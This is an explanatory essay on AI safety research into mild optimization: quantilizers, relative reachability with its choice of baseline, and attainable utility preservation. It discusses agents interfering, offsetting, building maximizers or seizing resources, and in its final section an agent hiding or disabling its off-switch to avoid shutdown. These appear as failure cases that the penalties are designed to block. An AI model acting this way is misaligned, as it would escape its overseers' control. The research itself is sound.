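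To prove this, suppose a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D. If a cost function is positive for that action and zero for all others, the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times D's, which breaks the condition. So any rule that meets the condition gives each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. The agent does best within these caps by giving the top-ranked action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

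Because the condition covers every cost function, the problem can be treated as a game against an opponent. The designer commits to a rule. The opponent sees the rule and then assigns hidden costs to actions, keeping the expected cost under D at or below some amount k. The opponent does best by putting all the cost on the action whose probability under the rule is highest relative to its probability under D. In the car example, that action for the maximizer is painting the street, which it is 10,000 times as likely to choose as D is, so the expected cost is 10,000k. Against the 0.1-quantilizer, the opponent can't raise the expected cost above 10k.

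*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the assumption as the "least convenient possible cost function" that doesn't assign much expected cost to the average action. The assumption is sensible even if no real opponent exists, because the opponent represents the designer's ignorance about where the harm lies. A designer who knew more could do better. If the only hidden cost were painting other people's cars, for example, banning that would protect the neighbours completely and allow the agent to maximize otherwise.

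In January 2016 Taylor applied the same reasoning to Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy U differs from the true utility by at most k on average over D. An action that is very rare under D can have an enormous error without raising this average much, so an extreme score for a rare action is weak evidence that the action is good. For a q-quantilizer, the true expected utility is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q

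This gives the designer a way to choose q. In the car example with k = 0.001, imitating D guarantees a true utility of 0.838, the 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 0.940, and the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.980. At q = 0.0001 the guarantee falls to about −9. If the proxy is much worse, with k = 0.1, imitation guarantees 0.739 and the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees slightly less than zero. The designer should then imitate D. Taylor also allowed the agent to do nothing when no rule guarantees a better result than inaction.

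These guarantees depend on the randomness. An agent that instead maximizes a weighted sum of U and similarity to D usually settles on a single action. Carey points out that the cost of that action can be unlimited when there is a continuum of actions, such as the possible angles of a steering wheel. Each exact angle has zero probability under D, so the opponent can attach any cost to the chosen angle without raising D's expected cost.

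The quantilizer does very well by Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness because it led to an optimality theorem. Earlier writing on mild optimization had produced many examples of failure but nothing like such a theorem. The theorem's practical value depends on whether hidden costs are never negative and are rare under D. Later work examined other assumptions.

### Why a quantilizer need not build a maximizer

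Armstrong objected that building a maximizer may be an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. A quantilizer has no threshold to reach, and according to MIRI, maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being an effective way to quantilize. If D gives building a maximizer a probability of one in ten million, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in 100,000 chance of building one, even if doing so has the highest expected utility.

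The definition of a quantilizer does not mention self-modification or successors, but the general bound covers building a maximizer as it does any other action with hidden harm. It also covers seizing resources, which many objectives would reward. This partly satisfies Arbital's proposal to count the optimization done by an agent's creations against the agent.

The reply works only if building a powerful optimizer is rare under D. Suppose D describes software engineers, and 2% of them would respond to a hard problem by writing a powerful optimizer and letting it run. If that option ranks first, it fills the entire top 1%, and the 0.01-quantilizer chooses it every time. Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer is not indifferent to becoming a maximizer, but its tendency to stay mild comes from the people it imitates and would be no more stable than theirs.

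### Targeted impact

Taylor also proposed a way to get more of the benefits of maximization without a matching increase in its downsides. The designer requires the quantilizer to have low impact only within a specified, restricted domain. MIRI calls this "targeted-impact" quantilization.

For example, suppose a delivery robot chooses one of 100 routes and one of 1,000 ways to pack its box, and D makes all 100,000 combinations equally likely. An ordinary 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best 10,000 combinations. If the designers are sure that all the hidden costs come from the route, they could instead let the robot use the best packing every time and choose at random among the ten best routes. The expected cost is still at most ten times D's because each route is at most ten times as likely as under D, even though some combinations are 10,000 times as likely.

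The scheme is then safe only if the designers are right about where the costs are. If the best packing puts a leaking battery next to the customer's medicine, the robot packs the box that way on every trip, 1,000 times as often as it would under D. The scheme resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of exempting an AI's message from the impact penalty. In both, the designers get useful work by giving up protection in one place, so they need another reason to think that place is safe.

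Taylor's work on mild optimization also comes closest to low impact here. An ordinary quantilizer has low impact only as a by-product, since it tends to leave things alone as much as the people in D do. If they routinely make large changes, the quantilizer will too.

### Repeated decisions

The bound applies to one decision. An agent that quantilizes repeatedly can drift very far from D, because the factors multiply. If it makes ten separate decisions with q = 0.1, each choice can become up to 10 times as likely as under D, so a particular sequence of ten choices can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. For example, if D chooses independently among ten equally likely options each time, it produces any given sequence with probability 10⁻¹⁰, while the quantilizer always takes the top option and so produces the same sequence every time. If the agent had instead quantilized once over whole sequences,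 no sequence would have become more than 10 times as likely.

Taylor gave an example with two games. In each, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and D is uniform over that range. With q = 0.125, an agent that quantilizes each game separately picks two numbers of at least 0.875. An agent that quantilizes over both games together picks at random among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. If the hidden cost lies entirely in pairs where both numbers are at least 0.875, the expected cost is 64 times that under D when the agent quantilizes separately and 8 times when it quantilizes jointly.

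Quantilizing the whole plan is safer, but the agent performs much worse. In the two games, it earns 1.875 on average when it decides each game separately and about 1.67 when it decides them jointly. The gap widens with the number of games. Over 100 games with q = 0.1, an agent that quantilizes each game earns 95 on average, while one that quantilizes the full sequence earns only about 55. Pure imitation would earn 50. Quantilizing the full sequence adds so little because nearly all random sequences total close to 50, and even the top tenth are not much better. For an agent that acts thousands of times a day, a strong guarantee over its whole life may leave it barely more useful than a copy of a human.

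If hidden costs added up across decisions, as they might for a robot that breaks a vase now and then, a quantilizer could safely make each decision separately. Each decision's expected cost would be at most 1/q times D's, and so would the total. But Taylor used a deliberately contrived example to show how dangerous this assumption could be. A trading AI decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share of Google, and D makes both equally likely. Another computer records the decisions as zeros and ones, and after a million decisions it runs the result as a program. If the trades happen to spell out the code of a hostile AI, the outcome is a disaster. Yet no single trade was more than twice as likely as under D, so assuming that costs add up would make the AI look at most twice as costly as random trading.

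Taylor acknowledged that quantilizing each trade independently would not lead to this outcome, and thought that independent quantilization is usually not dangerous. But she did not have a condition strict enough to rule out the trading AI and loose enough to permit ordinary repeated decisions. Until someone finds one, the designer has to decide what counts as a single decision, and the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on that choice.

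### Extreme consequences and the need for a useful D

Taylor identified another limit of quantilizers. Small causes can have large effects years later, so most ordinary actions may turn out either very good or very bad. Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. D's average effect is zero, but its expected hidden cost is 500, since c counts only the harm. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the bound on expected cost is then 5,000, which is more harm than the worst action can do, so the bound guarantees nothing. The top tenth of actions by proxy utility could all be harmful. Taylor worried that a quantilizer may preserve most of D's expected cost but not the benefit that balanced it. She left open how much this matters in practice.

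The choice of D is a more immediate difficulty, and Taylor and colleagues call it the main problem with quantilizers. Sampling from D has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. These requirements conflict for hard tasks, because a quantilizer can make any action, good or bad, at most 1/q times as likely as it is under D. If a person would find a cure for a disease in one attempt out of 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it in at most one out of 100. Lowering q to 1 in 10,000 might make success almost certain, but a catastrophic action that D takes once in a million attempts could then occur once in 100.

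The case for using a quantilizer therefore depends on how much more common success is than catastrophe under D. This ratio is probably high for everyday work, so a quantilizer may offer a good trade-off there. The case is weakest for the very ambitious projects that people would most want a powerful AI to carry out, because humans rarely succeed at these and have little experience of how they go wrong. Researchers studied the choice of D in more detail after 2017.

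### How much of mild optimization the definition captures

Taylor and colleagues want a mild optimizer to use plans that are clever but not maximally clever, and a quantilizer captures this part of their informal goal. However thoroughly it searches, its probability of choosing any given plan is at most a known multiple of the trusted source's, so it cannot rely on a brilliant plan that the source would almost never choose.

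The definition does not limit how much effort an agent puts into finding the top 1% of actions. The agent could run enormous simulations of each action, and the theorem would still hold. If these calculations have side effects, for instance because the agent takes over other computers to run them, the bound does not cover those effects unless the designer includes the calculations among the actions in D.

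A quantilizer also lacks a satisficer's absolute standard for what is good enough, although MIRI presents quantilization as a formalization of satisficing. It selects actions only by how they rank against the alternatives. If nine out of ten people would paint the car perfectly well, a 0.01-quantilizer still selects from the top 1%, although there is almost nothing to gain. On a task at which nearly everyone fails, it may choose an action that isn't good enough.

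Game designers have long used a different kind of mildness, which Taylor and colleagues also mention. They limit how many moves ahead a program can search so that people enjoy playing against it. A chess program limited in this way does little computation and plays the best move it finds, even if that move would look odd to a person. A quantilizer based on human play could search every line to the end of the game, but it would then choose at random from the best 1% of the moves that people make.

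## Relative reachability and the choice of baseline, 2018

A quantilizer protects a vase only as well as the people it imitates would. An impact penalty should protect it whatever people usually do, so the designer needs a formula for how much the agent has changed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, split this formula into two parts that designers can choose separately. The baseline is the state with which the formula compares the present one, and the deviation measure determines how far the present state lies from it. At each step t the agent receives

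r(s_t, a_t) − λ d(s_t; s′_t)

where s_t is the present state, s′_t is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Earlier methods had made both choices at once. Safe exploration methods, which try to keep agents from doing damage while they learn, checked whether the agent could still return to its starting state. Armstrong and Levinstein measured the difference between the actual world and one in which the AI never ran. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a blog post about the paper, argued that each approach made one good choice, the first by considering what the agent can still reach and the second by comparing the present with what would have happened by default. Separating the choices lets a designer combine the good ones and trace each failure to the choice that causes it. This separation has lasted better than any particular baseline or measure,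 including the paper's own.

The first version of the paper, from June 2018, considered two baselines, the starting state and inaction. The researcher Alexander Turner was then developing attainable utility preservation, which used a third, stepwise inaction, and he and Krakovna discussed on the Alignment Forum how to recombine parts of their methods. The revised version, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, adopted stepwise inaction and tested Turner's measure alongside relative reachability.

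### Interference and the starting state

The starting state is the easiest baseline to compute, but it makes the agent responsible for everything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a conveyor-belt restaurant. A sushi dish moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a human eats it when it reaches the end. Any task the agent has is unrelated to the sushi. Once the human has eaten the sushi, the agent can never reach a state that contains it, and may be penalized for this at every later step. The agent can avoid the penalty by pushing the dish off the belt, which is clearly interference.

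The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. This baseline is harder to compute because it requires simulating events that never happened. Outside a gridworld, it is also often unclear what counts as doing nothing.

At first, interference was only an example. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a reasonably formal definition took longer to find. It appeared two years later, when Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, proposed removing the task reward so that only the reward or penalty for side effects remains. Let W_π(s₀) be the expected discounted total that an agent then collects from the starting state s₀ if it follows policy π, and let π₀ be the default policy, such as doing nothing.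 There is an interference incentive if some policy π has

W_π(s₀) > W_π₀(s₀)

In other words, an agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the default.

By this definition, using the inaction baseline is enough to remove the problem. In a deterministic environment, an agent that does nothing is always in its baseline state. Its total penalty is therefore zero, and no other policy can have a lower one. This holds for any deviation measure d, however crude, that is never negative and is zero when the two states are the same.

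Chance events complicate the choice of baseline. Suppose a human walks into the room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the human in those cases, but it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. Averaging over the two possibilities loses this distinction, so the formula has to compare each course of events with what would have happened in that same case if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggested fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, but they did not know how to do the same outside a simulation.

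### Offsetting over a 20-step episode

The inaction baseline causes problems when the agent's task is to prevent something. In a variant of the restaurant example, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent receives a one-time reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt.

The timing follows from the rules in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the published code for these tests. Each episode lasts 20 steps. If nobody touches the vase, it breaks on step 4. The agent can push it off the belt on step 2. If the agent then walks around to the other side in four moves and pushes the vase back on step 7, it breaks on step 9. Suppose, as an invented penalty, the agent loses 1 point for every step that ends with the vase in a different place or condition from the baseline.

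| Plan | Total with the inaction baseline | Total with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue the vase and leave it | 50 − 19 = 31 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| Rescue the vase, then put it back | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

With the inaction baseline, an agent that keeps the vase safe loses a point on every step from 2 to 20, because the vase would have broken by default. An agent that puts the vase back stops losing points after step 8. It has collected its 50 points, and the world is again as it would have been without the agent. This is a small, computable version of Arbital's example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills people to restore the death rate.

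Adjusting the weight does not make the agent rescue the vase and then leave it alone. If the penalty is p points per step, leaving the vase safe earns 50 − 19p and breaking it earns 50 − 7p, so breaking it is better for every positive p. Once p exceeds about 7.1, the agent prefers not to touch the vase. In the paper's first version, an agent penalized for its distance from the inaction baseline showed the same pattern, putting the vase back when λ was low and ignoring it when λ was high.

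### The stepwise baseline and delayed effects

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. In the table, the agent receives a 1-point penalty for rescuing the vase, because the vase would otherwise have stayed on the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent receives no further penalty for keeping it safe. Putting the vase back adds another point to the penalty and gains the agent nothing. The baseline also gives the agent no reason to interfere with the human, who eats the sushi whether or not the agent skips its latest move.

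A comparison over one step can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase breaks some steps later, when it would break whatever the agent did. A reachability measure might register the loss at the moment of the drop, if nothing could catch the vase. It would miss the loss if the agent could still step in but didn't. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a moving belt but could easily take it off again. There is no penalty at that point, because no state is out of reach yet. There is also none when the last chance to rescue the vase passes, because doing nothing would have missed that chance too.

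Designers therefore combine the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts. After each action, the agent uses a model of its environment to predict what would follow if it did nothing from then on. It also predicts what would have followed if it had done nothing instead of taking that action. In the high-rise example, the vase breaks only in the first prediction, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it lets go.

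Even with rollouts, an agent can lack an incentive to prevent a delayed effect of its own action. In a 2020 example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The rollout predicts this, so the agent incurs a penalty for opening the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, inaction would leave the door open and the vase broken, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The ordinary inaction baseline does better here because it compares the outcome with a world in which the agent stayed at home and the vase is whole, so closing the door reduces the penalty.

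### Good and bad offsetting

Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. But the open door was only a means of getting to the store, while keeping the vase on the belt safe was the point of the task. The inaction baseline encourages offsetting in both cases and the stepwise baseline discourages it in both, so neither captures this important difference.

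By 2020 Krakovna had gone back to the inaction baseline and wanted the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. On this view, the vase test is flawed because it rewards the agent for the event of removing the vase from the belt and takes nothing away if the vase then breaks. Suppose the designer instead gives 3 points for every step that ends with the vase off the belt. With the inaction baseline and a penalty of 1 per step, leaving the vase safe earns 57 − 19 = 38, while putting it back earns 15 − 7 = 8. Krakovna told AXRP that the original reward had caused trouble from the beginning. In the first version of the environment, the agent repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off again to collect more reward, until she changed the layout to make a second rescue impossible.

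The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, doubted that this solution would work for ambitious tasks. People want a cure for cancer partly because patients will live longer and because of what they will do with that time, and it seems very hard to put all of that into a reward function. Krakovna agreed. She suggested restarting the baseline when the agent completes its task, but said that this felt "a bit hacky" and that she did not have a good answer. Filan's objection seems right, because a designer needs to know something about what people want in order to tell good offsetting from bad, and researchers had hoped that low impact could be defined without such knowledge.

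### From unreachability to relative reachability

The deviation measure is the other half of the penalty. A plain distance between states is symmetric, so the agent pays as much for saving a vase that was about to break as for breaking one that was safe. Krakovna and colleagues wanted irreversible effects to cost more than reversible ones. They therefore built their measures on reachability, which expresses how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

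reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γᴺ ]

Here N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γᴺ counts as 0 if it never arrives. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. As γ approaches 1, travel time stops mattering and reachability becomes the highest probability of ever reaching y. In a deterministic environment, this undiscounted version is 1 if the agent can get to y and 0 if it can't.

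The simplest measure built on this is unreachability, the difficulty of getting to the baseline state s′ from the present state s:

d(s; s′) = 1 − reach(s; s′)

After one irreversible action, the baseline state is out of reach and the undiscounted unreachability penalty is at its maximum of 1, so the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna called this a "what the hell effect". If the task requires an irreversible action, such as breaking eggs, the penalty gives the agent no further reason to be careful.

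Relative reachability looks at every state y instead of only the baseline. It averages how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( reach(s′; y) − reach(s; y), 0 )

where |S| is the number of states. The maximum with 0 means that only losses count, so the agent can't make up for closing off some states by opening others.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four states, in which the agent can break either vase but can't repair it. The table shows the undiscounted penalties when both vases are whole in the baseline.

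| Present state | States still in reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One broken | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

Breaking a second vase now raises the penalty, though by less than breaking the first. By the same calculation, breaking k vases in a room with many gives a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, because each breakage halves the number of reachable states. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds less than 0.001, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is only about twice the penalty for breaking one. An agent whose task requires breaking seven or eight would therefore have very little reason to spare the rest, which brings back much of the problem the measure was designed to solve. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states people value and learning those weights from human feedback.

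In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues gave a reason for counting states. Side effects matter because someone may want to do something else in the same place later, such as putting flowers in the vase. If each state is the goal of a possible future task, losing access to the state means losing that task. The researchers used this idea to derive a reward for preserving future tasks. In environments without chance events, this reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

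The measure therefore counts only lost options, which makes it much narrower than the ordinary idea of impact. If an agent took every book in a library off its shelf and piled them on the floor, the undiscounted penalty would be zero as long as the agent could put them back. Krakovna acknowledged in 2018 that people may care about some effects that don't reduce future options.

### The experiments

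A third gridworld tests for side effects. A box stands between the agent and its goal, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. The designer's performance score, which the agent never observes, subtracts another 10 if the box ends up in the corner. The short path therefore earns more reward than the long one, 45 to 43, but a lower performance score, 35 to 43.

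Unreachability fails this test. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, it ends up on the other side and can't return both itself and the box to their original positions. The penalty is maximal on both paths, so the agent takes the shorter one. With relative reachability, pushing the box into the corner gets a larger penalty because it rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

In the paper's first version, Krakovna and colleagues compared five penalties and averaged the results over five runs. Only undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline passed all three tests. In the box environment, it produced the safe path for values of λ from 0.05 to 2, while the penalties based on distance or on returning to the start failed at every value. It had one small flaw in the sushi test, where the agent occasionally pushed the dish off the belt by accident and left it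 there because it could still reach the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues also warned that a discounted version might lead to offsetting in long episodes.

The revised version confirmed this. It used 20 random seeds and tabular Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates it after every step. Krakovna and colleagues tested each combination of baseline and deviation measure and tuned λ separately for each environment. The next table lists the tests each combination failed, according to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on DeepMind's safety research blog that summarizes the results. All the measures in the table penalize only decreases.

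| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Vase, box | Box |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Sushi | None | None |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Attainable utility, discounted | Sushi | Vase | None |

Most of the table fits the earlier arguments. The starting state baseline leads the agent to interfere with the sushi, the inaction baseline leads it to offset in the vase test, and unreachability leads it to put the box in the corner whatever the baseline. The exception is that unreachability with the starting state baseline passes the sushi test, but only because the agent can't return to the exact starting state even if it saves the sushi. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and doesn't affect what the agent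 does with the sushi. Krakovna later called this an artefact of the gridworld.

Undiscounted relative reachability avoids offsetting even with the inaction baseline. After rescuing the vase, the agent could still put it back and let it break, so the baseline state remains reachable and the penalty is zero. With discounting, the broken vase is at least seven steps away, so its reachability falls to 0.93 or less when γ = 0.99. This small loss recurs at every step while the vase is safe.

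The combination from the first version still passed all of these tests, so they did not require the stepwise baseline. The case for changing the baseline depends on also wanting to penalize reversible effects. For example, an owner would object to a robot leaving the furniture in a heap, even if the robot could put everything back. Once the measure penalizes such effects, the inaction baseline leads to offsetting.

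Offsetting also returned when the penalty counted increases in reachability as well as decreases. Saving the vase makes more states reachable than the default would, so even the undiscounted agent could then reduce its penalty by undoing the rescue. The blog post concludes that the baseline causes interference and offsetting, that a suitable deviation measure can sometimes suppress them, and that no baseline can make up for a measure insensitive to magnitude. The results support these conclusions for the combinations tested.

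The experiments show much less about how well the penalty would work elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues built the conveyor belt to expose two failures they already had in mind. The agent also needed a model of what would happen if it did nothing. A designer can tune λ for each environment when they can see a score hidden from the agent, but nobody has such a score for a real kitchen. Relative reachability also compares every pair of states, and a room with 20 vases has more than a million states and a trillion pairs. The paper proposed using a smaller set of representative states and left this to later work.

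### Why the omelette needs a reward

Krakovna and colleagues wanted to penalize an effect if and only if it is unnecessary for the objective. The penalty should apply to the broken vase but not to the eggs broken for an omelette. Relative reachability alone does not make this distinction, because breaking an egg makes some states unreachable just as breaking a vase does, and the penalty formula does not depend on the task.

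The paper relies on the reward to separate the two cases. Suppose breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each carry a penalty of 0.5λ, going around the vase loses the robot 1 point, and making the omelette earns it 50. For any λ between 2 and 100, the robot goes around the vase and still makes the omelette. But if the only way around is long and loses 60 points, λ must be above 120 to protect the vase, and at that weight the robot won't make the omelette. Breaking the vase is now more convenient but no more necessary, since the robot can still go around it.

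The example shows that the method weighs how much an effect is worth, not whether the task requires it. Both criteria give the same result when the harmless way of doing a task is nearly as good as the harmful one, as in all the gridworlds. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight at which the agent could still complete its task. This comes closer to a test of necessity, because the agent then gives up most effects it can do without. It does not help in the example with the long detour, where the highest weight that still allows an omelette is just under 100 and the vase still breaks at that weight. The designer also has to find the weight for each task by trial and error.

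An alternative would be to put the intended effects into the baseline. Armstrong (2017) argued in *Low impact versus low side effects*, a post that followed a conversation with Krakovna, that the two goals call for different baselines and different weights. If an AI cured cancer and also warmed the surface of Venus by one degree, people who want few side effects would gladly accept the trade, but people who want low impact would be alarmed, because only an immensely powerful AI could have caused the warming. A low-impact AI can always match its baseline by doing nothing, whereas the baseline for an AI with few side effects might be a world without cancer in which nothing terrible has happened.

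That baseline would exempt the cure from the penalty, but somebody would have to describe such a world, and the AI might not be able to reach it. If it couldn't, it would have to choose which differences from that world to accept. In Armstrong's extreme example, an AI accepts changes to a few variables, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, so that it can control everyone's brains and bring all the other variables into line. Relative reachability avoids this difficulty by using the low-impact baseline to avoid side effects. That baseline doesn't include the task's intended effects, so if they close off any states they count as impact, and only the reward can offset them.

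## Attainable utility preservation, 2018 to 2020

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing how well it could do at various goals, whereas relative reachability considers which states the agent can still reach. Turner described AUP in 2018 on his blog, TurnTrout, after an earlier definition of his turned out to have problems.

Early that year Turner had tied impact to changes in the identity of objects, such as a vase becoming a heap of shards. He then found a dilemma that seemed to affect any penalty on effects in the world. Penalizing an agent for every effect encourages it to interfere, but penalizing it only for effects it causes itself gives it a reason to get people to cause them instead. He first took this as strong evidence that impact has no simple core, but later decided that the mistake was to think about effects on the world at all.

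Turner's new definition counts as impact any "change to our ability to achieve goals". It broadens the ordinary idea of a bad impact, which is roughly a decrease in that ability. By this definition, making one paperclip has a small impact because nearly everything else remains possible afterwards, while turning the planet into paperclips has an enormous one. Turner also wanted the measure to include gains, such as when an agent invents a powerful general-purpose algorithm and becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

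Working out what humanity can achieve would be complicated, so he measured what the agent itself can achieve as a proxy. The mathematics of AUP does not establish whether the two change together, which is an empirical question.

### Sixteen requirements for an impact measure

Turner's *Impact Measure Desiderata*, another post on TurnTrout, had listed the properties an impact measure would need before anyone could trust it in an arbitrarily powerful agent.

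| Requirement | What it asks of the measure |
|---|---|
| Goal-agnostic | Works with any task and trades impact off smoothly against success |
| Value-agnostic | Does not depend on knowledge of human values |
| Representation-agnostic | Gives the same result however the agent describes the world |
| Environment-agnostic | Works in any computable environment |
| Natural kind | Rests on a crisp, universal idea that makes sense of impact |
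| Apparently rational | Needs no hacks, such as beliefs the agent may never revise |
| Scope-sensitive | Penalizes larger impacts more |
| Irreversibility-sensitive | Penalizes impacts more the harder they are to undo |
| Corrigible | Never makes the agent harder to correct or switch off |
| Shutdown-safe | Penalizes plans that become dangerous if someone stops the agent halfway |
| No offsetting | Gives no reason to push the world back toward its default course |
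| No clinginess or scapegoating | Gives no reason to restrain other people or to use them |
| Knowably low impact | Lets designers bound the impact before they switch the agent on |
| Dynamically consistent | Gives the agent no reason to escape the measure later or through a successor |
| Plausibly efficient | Has a sensible approximation that a computer could run |
| Robust | Penalizes every objectively large impact, without a list of known loopholes |

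The requirement that an impact measure be value-agnostic shaped AUP the most. Designers want an impact measure in case they fail to teach an AI human values, and a measure that relied on the same learned values would fail too. Turner added that if designers could reliably measure good and bad change, they could solve the rest of the problem by having the agent maximize good change.

Krakovna and colleagues had proposed only four requirements, including that an effect should be penalized if and only if it is unnecessary for the task. Turner left this one out. He argued that it is unclear what "necessary" means when the task is a reward function, and that an unnecessary effect may just be the result of optimizing the reward harder than the designers would like. Most items on his own list concern usefulness, and only a few, such as natural kind and scope sensitivity, concern similarity, in Carnap's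 sense, to the ordinary idea.

When Turner introduced AUP, he ticked all sixteen criteria, with a tick meaning anything from "probably true" to "provably true". Some of the ticks were generous. For example, he ticked plausible efficiency while writing that he did not know how to make the method tractable and keep its other properties. He later added a note to the list saying that he no longer endorsed grading impact measures this way.

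### The penalty and its scale

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave AUP a simpler form for Markov decision processes. Besides the task reward R, the designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions. Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility for the i-th of these, the most discounted reward of that kind the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up how much the action changes each one, compared with doing nothing for a step:

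Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op) |

A scaling term adds up everything the agent could attain after the no-op:

Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, no-op)

The agent then maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

With γ = 0.9 and one auxiliary reward that gives 1 for every step at which the vase is whole, the robot at the door can still collect a discounted total of 10 if it waits. If it goes straight, it collects 1 for the present step and nothing afterwards. The penalty for going straight is therefore 9. Dividing this by the scale of 10 and multiplying by λ gives 0.9λ, so the robot's reward for the crossing falls from 1 to 1 − 0.9λ. Going around does not affect the vase, so it incurs no penalty and still earns 0.9. The robot therefore takes the detour for any λ above 1/9.

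The scale stops arbitrary units from affecting the result. If the designer multiplied the auxiliary reward by 1,000, the penalty and the scale would both grow a thousandfold and the robot would behave as before. The scale also gives λ a rough meaning. In the experiments below, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward afterwards. The penalty then equals the scale, and the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching a goal worth 1, so it never finishes if λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues also proved that, under the usual assumptions about exploration and learning rates, Q-learning converges on R_AUP while the agent is still learning the auxiliary values.

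The more ambitious 2018 version used an auxiliary set of every computable utility function, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and its unit of impact was the penalty for making a single paperclip. Turner proved that an agent can't change its ability to maximize its own utility function without changing its ability to maximize at least one other, so every helpful action incurs some penalty. The proof doesn't show that the penalty is large when people would call the impact large, which the designer needs to know.

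### Relative reachability as a special case

In their revised paper, Krakovna and colleagues wrote both measures as instances of one formula:

d(s; s′) = Σ_x w_x f( V_x(s′) − V_x(s) )

Here x ranges over sources of value, w_x is a weight, and f determines which differences count. For relative reachability, each x is a state, V_x is how easily the agent can reach it, and f keeps only decreases. For AUP, each x is a reward function, V_x is the attainable utility, and f takes the absolute value.

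To turn AUP into relative reachability, a designer needs one auxiliary reward per state, which gives 1 for being in that state and 0 otherwise. The agent must be able to collect each reward at most once per episode. A reward collected after N steps is then worth γᴺ, and its highest expected value is exactly the reachability of the state. Without this limit, the agent could stay in the state and collect 1 at every step, which adds up to 250 when γ = 0.996, and the value would also depend on how long the agent can remain. Turner and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by capping the values at 1. The designer must also count only decreases in these values and use the same baseline as relative reachability.

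Because AUP is more general, it can use one learned Q-function for each auxiliary reward instead of comparing every pair of states. The designer decides how many auxiliary rewards to use and can choose informative ones. Turner and colleagues imagine training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeping the Q-functions. On a later, more ambitious task, AUP would penalize the robot for anything that affected its ability to do those jobs, even though nobody had listed what could go wrong.

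### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues use the example of shutdown to explain why an agent should be penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers are about to switch it off. If it hides, it keeps abilities it would have lost by doing nothing, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage hiding. An absolute penalty does, because it also applies to increases, and hiding leaves the agent able to achieve much more than doing nothing would.

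Turner had worked through an example in 2018. An agent stands in a row of three squares and has three auxiliary goals, one for being in each square. It can achieve any of them while it is on and none once it is off. It believes there is a 95% chance that a human will shut it down. In those cases, disabling the off-switch raises all three attainable utilities from 0 to 1, so the average change is 0.95. Dividing this by the unit of impact, 0.5, gives a scaled penalty of 1.9. The task is worth at most 1, less than the penalty, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Shutting itself down has a smaller penalty of 0.1, because the agent would lose its ability to achieve the goals in the 5% of cases where the human would have left it on.

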